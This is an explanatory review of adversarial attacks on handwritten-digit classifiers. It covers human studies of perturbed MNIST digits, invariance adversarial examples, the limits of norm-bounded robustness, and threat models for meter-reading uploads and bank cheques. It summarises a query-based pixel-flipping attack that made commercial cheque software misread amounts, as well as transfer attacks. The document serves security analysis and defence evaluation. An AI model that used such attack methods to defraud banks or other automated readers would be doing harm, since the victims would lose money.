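None of the reader studies here asked people to judge whether a single image had been attacked. Such a test would need to mix clean and attacked digits and count false alarms as well as correct detections, since a person who called every image attacked would catch every attack. The result would also depend on how well the participants knew MNIST. Someone who has looked through a hundred of its digits expects a completely black background and would probably find grey speckle suspicious, while a newcomer might take it for a poor scan.

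*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* reports that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher for its attacked digits than for clean ones. Calculating this sum doesn't require the original image, but the result shows only that a computer could detect the changes made by that attack.

### Reading digits with altered pixels

The same paper has the most direct evidence on whether people can read attacked digits. The researchers recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, participants saw three original or altered MNIST images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one.

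| Images | Accepted as a digit | Read as the correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% of pixels changed | not given | 71% |

The first row is based on 222 readings and the other two on 1,707 combined. The threshold of 14.29% corresponds to 112 pixels, but a successful attack changed only 32 on average, so most attacked digits were well below the level at which people could no longer read them reliably. People still misread about 10% of the images below the threshold, roughly twice the rate for unaltered ones.

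A further 5,355 readings tested how the size of each pixel's change affected legibility. With changes of up to 0.7, people read the digits about as well as the originals. Accuracy fell to 90% when the attack brightened pixels by the full range and to 90.5% when it darkened them by the same amount. The darkening attack had seemed harder to see, but people misread its images about as often. Removing part of a stroke can make a digit ambiguous even when the gap is hard to notice.

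The paper also claims that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the experiment did not test whether they saw one. 32 white dots on a black background would be easy to see.

The attack changes a few pixels as far as possible, whereas $L_\infty$ attacks such as FGSM and PGD change hundreds of pixels by a limited amount. Turning 32 black pixels white has an $L_2$ size of 5.7, close to the 6.2 calculated earlier for FGSM on an idealised digit at a budget of 0.3. But changes of equal $L_2$ size may not leave digits equally legible, so the 90% cannot be carried over on that basis. People can plausibly still read most FGSM and PGD digits at 0.3, because changes of 0.7 to individual pixels did little harm, although the background speckle covers far more pixels.

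### Moving a digit towards another one

Scattering dots over an image is a poor way to change which digit people read. Tramèr and colleagues searched the norm ball for images that people would read as a different digit but a robust network would still classify as the original. They call these invariance adversarial examples because the network fails to respond to a real change in the digit.

For each test digit, the automated search looks for a similar training digit with a different label. It rotates the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, and slants and resizes them to find a version close to the test digit. For an $L_\infty$ budget, it restricts the search to suitable targets, such as a 7 or a 4 when the test digit is a 1. It then moves every pixel of the test digit towards the target as far as the budget allows.

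The $L_0$ version marks every pixel that differs from the target by more than half the range, groups these pixels into regions, and tries each combination of regions. An image-generating network scores how much each result resembles a digit of the new class. Turning an 8 into a 3, for instance, may require changing only the region that opens the left side of the loops. The successful $L_0$ images differed from the originals by 25.9 pixels on average.

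Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 images automatically for each norm and budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. They then asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of which were unmodified. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who labelled it gave it the same new label.

| Images | Share that readers relabelled |
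|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| $L_0$, automated | 55% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The unmodified digits gave readers no trouble. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The 21% may be slightly too high. An earlier version of the study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, gives the same figure in its table, but its text reports only 14 images on which readers agreed that the label had changed and 74 on which they agreed that it had not. The most likely explanation is that the table also includes images for which a new label merely received the most votes. The $L_0$ figures, 48 images in the earlier text and 55% in the table, also fit this explanation. In addition, the 40 people gave only about 2,000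 labels to more than 300 altered images, an average of fewer than seven per image, so one person could decide the outcome for an image.

The jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-made images is too large to blame on this, and simple arithmetic suggests a reason for it. Suppose the editor wants to draw a new stroke on the black background and hide an old white one. The new stroke can be at most $\varepsilon$ brighter than its surroundings. To hide the old one, the editor can dim it and brighten the background beside it, which leaves the contrast of $1-2\varepsilon$ calculated earlier. The new stroke stands out more than the old one when

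$$\varepsilon > 1-2\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon > \tfrac13$$

With a budget of 0.3, the old stroke has more contrast than the new one (0.4 against 0.3), but with a budget of 0.4, the new stroke has more (0.4 against 0.2). The automated method copies the target's black background, so it does not hide old strokes in this way. This may be why it gained much less from the larger budget.

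Tramèr and colleagues built these images from other digits, without using the gradient of any network they tested. The images show what the norm ball contains but provide little evidence about what PGD produces. PGD images need not resemble another digit, so the 21% figure does not estimate how often people misread PGD images at 0.3.

### Networks that miss the change

For the images that readers had relabelled, Tramèr and colleagues checked how often different classifiers gave the readers' new label:

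| Classifier | $L_0$ | $L_\infty$ 0.3 | $L_\infty$ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Designed for $L_0$ robustness | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Generative | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Generative with binarisation | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_2$ 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Some of these tests go beyond what a defence was built for, such as testing the $L_\infty$-trained network at 0.4. Within its own budget of 0.3, that network's labels differed from the readers' on every relabelled image. It scored 92% under 100 steps of PGD at the same budget when the original labels counted as correct. But if readers relabelled 21 of the 100 automated images and the network misclassified all 21, its accuracy on this sample is at most 79% against an attacker who may also change the digit.

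The comparison with the undefended network is less certain. In the earlier version of the study, the undefended network matched readers' labels on 54% of the $L_0$ images and 0% of the $L_\infty$ images at 0.3, so it did no better on these images than most of the robust networks. The $L_\infty$ group had about 21 relabelled images, so each image accounts for almost five percentage points.

A separate experiment is more convincing because it kept the network's design fixed and varied only the training. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against PGD with $L_\infty$ budgets between 0 and 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network's prediction changed when the digit did. Even networks trained with a budget below 0.1 did worse on this test than those with no adversarial training.

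Certification does not prevent this failure, because a valid proof can guarantee the original label on images that people now read as a different digit. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate, measured against the original labels, for all $L_\infty$ perturbations up to 0.4. At that budget it kept the original label on 96 of the 100 automated images, but it agreed with readers on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made images. Readers relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that always kept the original label would agree with them on the same 63% and 12%.

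Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because MNIST contains few images like these. Its digits are centred and clean, and a network can learn features that identify a digit in MNIST but would be unreliable elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting pixels brighter than 0.5. This count is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and remains one under $L_\infty$ noise of 0.4, but it is not what makes a digit an 8.

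They tried to weaken such features by rotating and shifting the training digits before each attack. The resulting networks agreed with human readers more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

### Why no single budget fits

A smaller budget would exclude many of the relabelled images, but also harmless changes that a classifier should withstand. To generalise this argument, Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human reading if, for every image, all other images of the same digit are closer than any image of a different digit.

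If the distance is not aligned, then for some image $x$, the nearest image that people read as a different digit, at distance $\varepsilon^*$, is closer than some other image they read as the same digit. With a budget up to $\varepsilon^*$, the ball around $x$ excludes the farther image of the same digit, and the network may misclassify it. With a larger budget, the ball includes the image of the different digit, and a network that gives the same output throughout the ball must misclassify that image.

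A perfectly aligned distance would avoid the dilemma, but finding one is as hard as solving digit recognition. With such a distance, a program could label every new image correctly by storing one example of each digit and copying the label of the closest one.

Real test cases show how far the usual norms are from this. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for pairs of different digits that lie close together, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One 7 and one 9 differ by only 3.21 in $L_2$. The idealised FGSM digit at 0.3 was 6.2 from its original, so this 7 may be nearer to a real 9 than to a speckled copy of itself:

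| Distance | From the 7 to the 9 | From a digit to its FGSM copy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 91 | 434 |
| $L_1$ | 19.9 | about 128 |
| $L_2$ | 3.21 | 6.2 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.996 | 0.3 |

The speckled copy is closer only under $L_\infty$. Goodfellow makes the same comparison with random noise and uses it to argue for $L_\infty$, on the ground that some norms preserve labels better than others. $L_\infty$ did poorly in the study by Fezza and colleagues, but they asked how visible the damage was, not what people thought the image showed, so the two findings do not conflict. Still, $L_\infty$ does not seem to be aligned with how people read digits either. Readers relabelled some images at 0.3, while Galloway and colleagues consider some uniform brightness shifts larger than 0.3 easy to read.

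The 7 and the 9 also support the untested concession by Mądry and colleagues that $L_2$ perturbations of about 4 could confuse people. A perturbation of 3.21 turns this 7 into a genuine 9. The image halfway between them is 1.6 from each, and a reader can't settle on both 7 and 9, so an $L_2$ change of 1.6 is enough to lose the original reading of at least one of the two digits. This pair is unusually close, so it doesn't show that 1.6 is too large for most digits, but the $L_2$ budget of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used is only slightly smaller.

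Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how the norm of a change relates to what people see in the altered image. According to Sen and colleagues, they used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that people can put two altered versions of an image into different categories even when both are equally far from the original in $L_0$, $L_2$ or $L_\infty$. Tramèr and colleagues add that $L_\infty$ changes of 25/255 (about 0.1) to the CIFAR-10 photographs could reliably make people choose the wrong label.

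### Images made without a budget

Researchers can avoid choosing a perturbation budget by asking people what they see and treating their answers as the standard. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this in *Controversial stimuli*, using images on which two digit classifiers disagree. At least one classifier must be wrong whatever people see, so researchers don't have to assume that an image still shows its original digit.

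To make an image that classifier $A$ reads as a 7 and classifier $B$ as a 3, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score:

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\ 1-p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

Here $p_A(7)$ is the probability that $A$ assigns to the presence of a 7. Each classifier computes a separate probability for each digit, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. The score is high only if $A$ assigns a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, while $B$ does the reverse. The search has no norm limit, and it can fail if the two classifiers are too similar.

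Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers and chose 20 images for each of the 36 possible pairs. They showed these 720 images and 100 ordinary test digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. People could give high ratings to several digits or to none.

When both classifiers were ordinary networks, the images mostly looked meaningless, although each network classified them as digits with high confidence. This was still true when one network was also trained on non-digit images. Images made with an $L_2$ adversarially trained network showed traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to see the digit that this network predicted. When one of the two classifiers was generative, the images were almost always readable digits that matched its prediction.

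The generative classifier of Schott and colleagues predicted people's ratings best, though no classifier explained them fully. Its advantage also held when the search began from real test digits instead of noise. Yet on the relabelled images of Tramèr and colleagues, the same type of classifier matched people's new label only 18% of the time at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, against 51% for an undefended network. Golan and colleagues did not limit how far the search could change an image, so an image had to resemble a 7 that the classifier could generate before it was classified as a 7. The images of Tramèr and colleagues stay close to a real digit, and its strokes are faded but still present. A classifier that compares pixels with its own generated digits may therefore still match the image to the original digit, even though people now read another.

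## Judging whether the attack is a realistic threat

A digit that people read as a 4 and a classifier reads as a 7 is useful to an attacker only if the classifier's answer decides something, such as how much a bank pays out. That depends on the whole system around the classifier, including the people who may look at the image, and robust accuracy doesn't measure it.

### A procedure

Anyone assessing a particular digit reader can work through five questions and stop when an answer rules the attack out:

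1. What does the attacker gain from a wrong answer? A cheque thief needs a higher amount, which calls for a targeted attack, while someone trying to disrupt a mail sorter is content with any wrong digit.
2. Who sees the image, and when? A person might check it before the machine acts, look at it months later in a dispute, or never see it.
3. Does the attacker control the pixels or only a piece of paper? A printer, a scanner and the reader's own preprocessing can all alter a perturbation before it reaches the classifier.
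4. What does the attacker know about the model? They may have its weights, or only its answers, and each query may cost money or raise an alarm.
5. Is there an easier way to get the same result?

Asking whether the attacker has an easier option rules out more attacks than one might expect. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses a common motivating example, a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

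### Five limits on the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they are allowed to submit. Applied to digits, their five categories look like this:

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Example with digits | Does visible speckle matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given image, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | A scanned 7 that a clerk will compare with the archived original | Yes, it gives the attack away |
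| Content-preserving change | A given image with any change that keeps its content | Another person's handwritten 7 with a line drawn beside it | Only if the 7 becomes hard to read |
| Non-suspicious input | Any image that looks genuine | A newly written 1 with a long flag, which the classifier reads as a 7 | Probably, if the reader knows what normal scans look like |
| Content-constrained input | Any image with the required content | A phone number that buyers can read but a website's filter misses | Only if the number becomes hard to read |
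| Unconstrained input | Anything | Random-looking noise that a form reader accepts as a 7 | No |

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", Gilmer et al. (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the attacker would have to use an indistinguishable change, but they were "unable to find a compelling example". A less noticeable change often helps, since it makes the attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who can't make the change invisible can usually make a visible one or start from a different image.

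The grey speckle that an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 leaves on a digit need not stop an attack if nobody inspects the image. Borji (2022) makes the same point in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* about systems that process millions of images, where having a person check each one would defeat the purpose of automation.

An attack can also be dangerous without a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues with changes of any size, as long as the digit stayed readable. One attack changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed no knowledge of the network. It found an error after a median of six queries, far fewer than the number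 of steps the strongest gradient attacks within the norm ball took. Some random lines may change what people read, for instance by adding a bar to a 1, so some of these errors may not be true misclassifications. The background attack mostly avoids this problem because it leaves the strokes unchanged.

An attacker can even submit unaltered digits until the classifier misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training made this slightly easier on MNIST, because it raised the error rate on clean images from 0.8% to 1.2%. An attacker would then need to submit about 83 digits on average to get an error, down from 125.

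### A digital upload that only a machine reads

Suppose a water company lets customers upload an image of a form with a handwritten meter reading. Software reads the digits and sends the bill, and nobody looks at the image unless there is a dispute.

A customer who wants a lower bill could simply write a lower number. The advantage of an adversarial example is that the stored image still shows the true reading, so the customer can blame the software if someone checks. The attack is therefore content-preserving, and speckle does it little harm unless an auditor becomes suspicious. The customer also needs a targeted attack, because if the first digit is a 4, only four of the nine wrong answers lower the bill.

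The customer controls every pixel, so a perturbation of 0.3 can reach the classifier almost intact if the software passes the grey image straight to it. In an 8-bit file, a black background pixel can rise to 76 out of 255, and lossless compression preserves that value. A white-box attack of this size makes an undefended network misclassify almost every digit.

Resizing would weaken the speckle. If a random half of the background pixels are at 0.3 and the rest are at 0, their standard deviation is 0.15. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves that to 0.075. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the gradient calculation and choose a perturbation that survives. A threshold at 0.5 is a bigger obstacle, because it removes the speckle and leaves only changes at the edges of strokes.

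The attack is therefore technically plausible here, but the customer would need the classifier's weights or a good substitute for them, and would gain little over writing a false number.

### A handwritten cheque

A cheque is harder to attack because the image passes through more stages and someone has a reason to check the result. The amount appears in both figures and words. The bank scans the cheque, converts the scan to black and white, crops both versions of the amount and reads each separately.

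An attacker with only a pen can't apply a typical gradient perturbation. If a digit 5 mm tall fills the 20-pixel height of an MNIST digit, each pixel covers a square of paper a quarter of a millimetre wide, and the attack requires a particular shade of grey in each square. The attacker would have to print the perturbation, and the printed pattern would have to line up with the classifier's pixel grid again after scanning and cropping.

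Take 0 as clean paper and 1 as solid ink. This is what can happen to three pixels under a perturbation of 0.3:

| Stage | Paper | Solid ink | Edge of a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| After the attack | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| After a threshold at 0.5, if the scan lines up perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After a scan that is off by half a pixel | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.375 |
| After a threshold at 0.5 on the shifted scan | 0 | 1 | 0 |

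In the shifted scan, each value is the average of the attacked pixel and an unchanged neighbour. That neighbour is ink for the solid-ink pixel and paper for the other two. The threshold removes the changes to the paper and the solid ink in both scans. The edge pixel turns from paper to ink only if the scan lines up, which the attacker doesn't control. If the attack had also raised the neighbouring paper pixel to 0.3, the change would survive the shift, because the edge value would be 0.525.

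Cropping adds more uncertainty. If a surviving edge change makes the digit 21 pixels tall instead of 20, a program that scales every digit to the same height will shrink the whole digit by about 5%, which changes its edges everywhere. This could help the attack or undo it.

An attack that makes the system misread the figures on a cheque leaves the amount in words unchanged, and the system flags the cheque if the two readings disagree. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in finance and computer networks, where some values must be consistent with each other and an attack that ignores this produces inputs that are "implausible or easily detectable".

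Finally, a person may look at the cheque. A legible original amount then works against the attacker, because anyone who compares the image with the payment can see that the bank paid too much. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a mismatch would only get the transaction reversed sooner, which may make ordinary forgery more attractive, since a good forgery also changes the amount the teller reads.

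### An attack on real cheque software

The strongest evidence that someone could attack a commercial digit reader comes from Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*. They licensed cheque-reading software from suppliers to major US banks and made it misread the amount in digits and the amount in words as the same wrong number on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one example, the software read a cheque for \$401 as \$701, with at least 80% confidence in each amount.

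One attack on black-and-white images doesn't use gradients, because a small change to a pixel disappears when the software rounds it, and larger steps along the gradient flip far too many pixels at once. The attack flips one pixel at a time and queries the software for its confidence in the correct answer. It flips only pixels on the border between black and white, so that the changes look like slightly rough edges. To use fewer queries, it first tries the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and other pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

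Cheques need an extra stage, because the software starts out so confident in the true amount that it may give no probability at all to alternatives. The attack first lowers its confidence in both readings. It then picks the wrong amount $i$ that maximises

$$\min\{F_C(i),\ F_L(i)\}$$

where $F_C$ and $F_L$ are the confidences that the software assigns to that amount in figures and in words. A targeted attack then pushes both readings towards it.

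The same approach works easily on single digits. Balkanski and colleagues attacked 100 black-and-white MNIST digits that a convolutional network had classified correctly. A simpler version of the attack, without the border rule, fooled the network on 80% of them by flipping at most seven pixels in each.

The cheque attack is less of a threat than its success rate might suggest. Attacks that succeeded with high confidence took an average of 1,615 queries for the amount in figures and 8,757 for the amount in words, or more than 10,000 per cheque, and the software reported its confidence each time. A thief using a bank's app would probably not see those confidence scores or be able to try so often. Someone who bought the same software could prepare the image in advance, but the researchers describe access as limited and the cost per query as significant.

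Balkanski and colleagues attacked image files rather than paper cheques. Their high-confidence attacks changed an average of about 12 pixels in the amount written in figures and 15 in the amount written in words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. If such an image covers a six-inch cheque, each pixel is about 0.15 mm across, so the marks would be difficult to print and scan reliably. They suggest avoiding paper by making an Android phone pass a stored file to the banking app as if it came from the camera. This would give the attacker control of the pixels, but they report no test of it on a live deposit.

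Balkanski and colleagues treat the \$1.3 billion that US banks lost to cheque fraud in 2018 as a reason to worry about their attack. The figure also supports Gilmer and colleagues' opposing argument that fraudsters already have methods that don't involve fooling a classifier.

### Printing, photographing and scanning

Some adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone in ordinary indoor light, and used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop the pictures automatically. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right after this process. If 100 attacked images fool the classifier as files and it correctly classifies 30 of them after printing and photographing, the rate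 is 30%.

In one experiment, a large fraction of adversarial images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed, even though the perturbations hadn't been prepared for the camera. An attacker who allowed for printing and photography might do better. The result shows that printing alone doesn't defeat these attacks. But we can infer little from it about cheques, because the classifier received colour photographs without the black-and-white threshold that removes most of the perturbation from a cheque image.

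Attacks designed for documents usually avoid faint noise. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) hides the perturbation in a visible watermark, which looks natural on a page and leaves the text readable. This white-box attack makes the OCR system output the attacker's chosen text. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made minor changes to printed text so that Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR system, replaced chosen words with their opposites. They list transfer to other OCR systems and use on physical paper as limitations.

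None of these studies printed and scanned handwritten digits that had been altered by an attack, tested a postal sorter, or reported a criminal using an adversarial example against a deployed digit reader. The lack of known incidents is only moderate evidence of safety, because a bank might record such a fraud as an ordinary reading error or never make it public.

### Attacking without the weights

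An attacker who lacks the weights can rely on transfer from a substitute network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with FGSM on two MNIST networks, one with adversarial training and one without, at a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues report these error rates:

| Target network | Images made on the target itself | Images made on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4% | 40.9% |
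| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 19.6% |

On the ordinary network, transferred images caused far fewer errors than a direct attack, but their 40.9% error rate would still be serious in a real system. On the adversarially trained network, transferred images caused slightly more errors than the direct attack, so a good white-box attack must be able to exceed the direct attack's 17.9% error rate.

The defender does much better after training against PGD. At a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was 96.0% accurate against a 40-step attack computed on a separately trained copy, and 95.7% accurate when the attack on the copy used 100 steps and 20 restarts. This longer attack raised the error rate by 3.1 points over clean images when it used the copy, and by 9.5 points when it used the network's own weights.

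This test still favours the attacker, who lacked the target's weights but had a copy with the same design, training data and training method. FGSM images made with a network of a different design reduced accuracy slightly more, to 95.4%, so the attacker doesn't need to match the target's design.

A more recent test used handwriting but not digits. El Khayati, Semma and colleagues (2026), in *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition*, attacked four networks small enough to run on phones and similar devices, using two sets of handwritten Arabic characters. They made PGD and FGSM images on a fifth network and transferred them. They also used Gaussian noise and two attacks that work from the target's answers: Square Attack, and Pixle, which rearranges pixels within an image. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

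| Network and character set | Clean | Gaussian noise | Transferred PGD | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, IFHCDB | 98.08 | 28.17 | 85.21 | 0.02 |
| SqueezeNet, IFHCDB | 95.01 | 46.27 | 58.83 | 0.00 |
| ShuffleNet, IFHCDB | 97.82 | 28.99 | 10.92 | 0.00 |
| MnasNet, IFHCDB | 91.97 | 24.70 | 3.98 | 5.42 |
| MobileNet, AHCD | 94.91 | 3.54 | 50.01 | 0.21 |
| SqueezeNet, AHCD | 95.00 | 7.65 | 65.73 | 84.13 |
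| ShuffleNet, AHCD | 95.15 | 3.57 | 17.80 | 0.51 |
| MnasNet, AHCD | 86.13 | 9.05 | 19.83 | 0.06 |

Transferred images made with the same method left one network with 85% accuracy and another with 4%, so an attacker who can't test the target has little idea how well the attack will work. Transferred FGSM images reduced accuracy almost exactly as much as PGD images did, despite PGD's extra steps.

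Random noise did more damage than transferred PGD in six of the eight rows, which makes the study hard to interpret. On AHCD, noise reduced two networks to about 3.6% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet. Random noise normally does far less damage than a gradient attack of the same size, so the noise was probably much stronger. El Khayati and colleagues describe the attacked characters as "almost imperceptible", but they state no perturbation budget and report no test with readers. The study is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could fool these small networks discreetly, though it does provide good evidence that they are fragile.

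### What real attackers do

Evidence from other kinds of system suggests that criminals rarely need gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. They then examined data from a phishing website detector that a security company had in use. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and a sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

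This is useful evidence about common practice, but the sample leaves out the most successful attacks because it includes only pages the detector was uncertain about, not those it confidently accepted as harmless. In a 2023 talk on the paper, the researchers asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

They also object to measuring an attack's effort only by its number of queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the time they spent was part of the effort. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

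*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's aims. In others, academics had attacked working systems without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. The cheque study is fairly similar to this second group, except that cheque fraud has an obvious motive.

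More recent work disagrees about what the lack of incidents implies. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks "a powerful research tool" but impractical against network intrusion detectors, because attackers can't see the gradients, outsiders can't normally query the detector, and the features depend on one another. Only some of this applies to digit readers. Anyone can download Tesseract and compute its gradients, the cheque researchers licensed commercial software, and an attacker can change each pixel of an uploaded image independently.

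*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they can try random changes and keep whichever works best. Gradients reduce the number of attempts, but the errors exist either way. For digits, the pixel-flipping attack on cheques supports this view, since it found errors in commercial software using only confidence scores.

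### What a norm-bounded test is worth

Gilmer and colleagues describe most work on defences as "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. They inferred the same basic rules from well over fifty papers: the attacker receives a random test image and may change it only within a norm ball. Real attackers can often choose their image and have no reason to keep their changes within the norm ball.

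According to the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues intended a toy problem from the start because it would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped a solution would carry over to more realistic attacks. By 2018, the best defences worked largely by training on the metric itself, and the protection didn't seem to extend to other kinds of change. The results with backgrounds and lines on MNIST are a clear example.

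Norm-bounded tests are still useful, partly because they are easy to score. Someone normally has to label each new image by hand, but within a small enough norm ball researchers can reuse the original image's label. They can then score millions of attacked images automatically, and anyone can repeat the measurement. Mądry and colleagues add that designers should state in advance which changes a defence resists, because otherwise it may stop only the attacks they happened to try.

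A classifier that changes its answer when people would still read the same digit fails a minimal requirement, whether or not a criminal would exploit the flaw. This argument is strong for small perturbation budgets but weaker at 0.3, where people no longer gave the original label to about a fifth of the images that Tramèr and colleagues had generated automatically. Meeting the requirement is much less informative than failing it, because the classifier may still misread a digit with a line drawn across it.

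Published defences have repeatedly failed, which is a separate problem. In a position paper, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame a decade of slow progress partly on researchers who optimised target metrics while neglecting rigorous, standardised evaluation. Most of the improvised defences proved flawed in later tests. These failures are a reason to run norm-bounded tests more carefully, and are consistent with the complaint that such tests leave out most realistic attacks.

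Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique but disagreed with one part of it. His co-authors argued that an attacker can exploit any error, so a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should count as less secure. He replied that some errors matter more than others. FGSM images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but an attacker can produce one at will, and it may fool several models. He recommended weighting accuracy on clean and attacked images by how often each is likely to occur.

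The MNIST figures of Mądry and colleagues make this calculation easy. If a share $q$ of all images comes from an attacker who uses FGSM at 0.3, the ordinary network (left) and the adversarially trained one (right) are equally accurate when

$$0.992(1-q) + 0.064q = 0.988(1-q) + 0.956q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.0045$, or about one image in 220. Above that rate, adversarial training pays for itself on accuracy alone. The calculation assumes that every attacker uses FGSM within the budget and has the weights of whichever network is in use. A reader that faces forged cheques or lines drawn across digits would need different figures.
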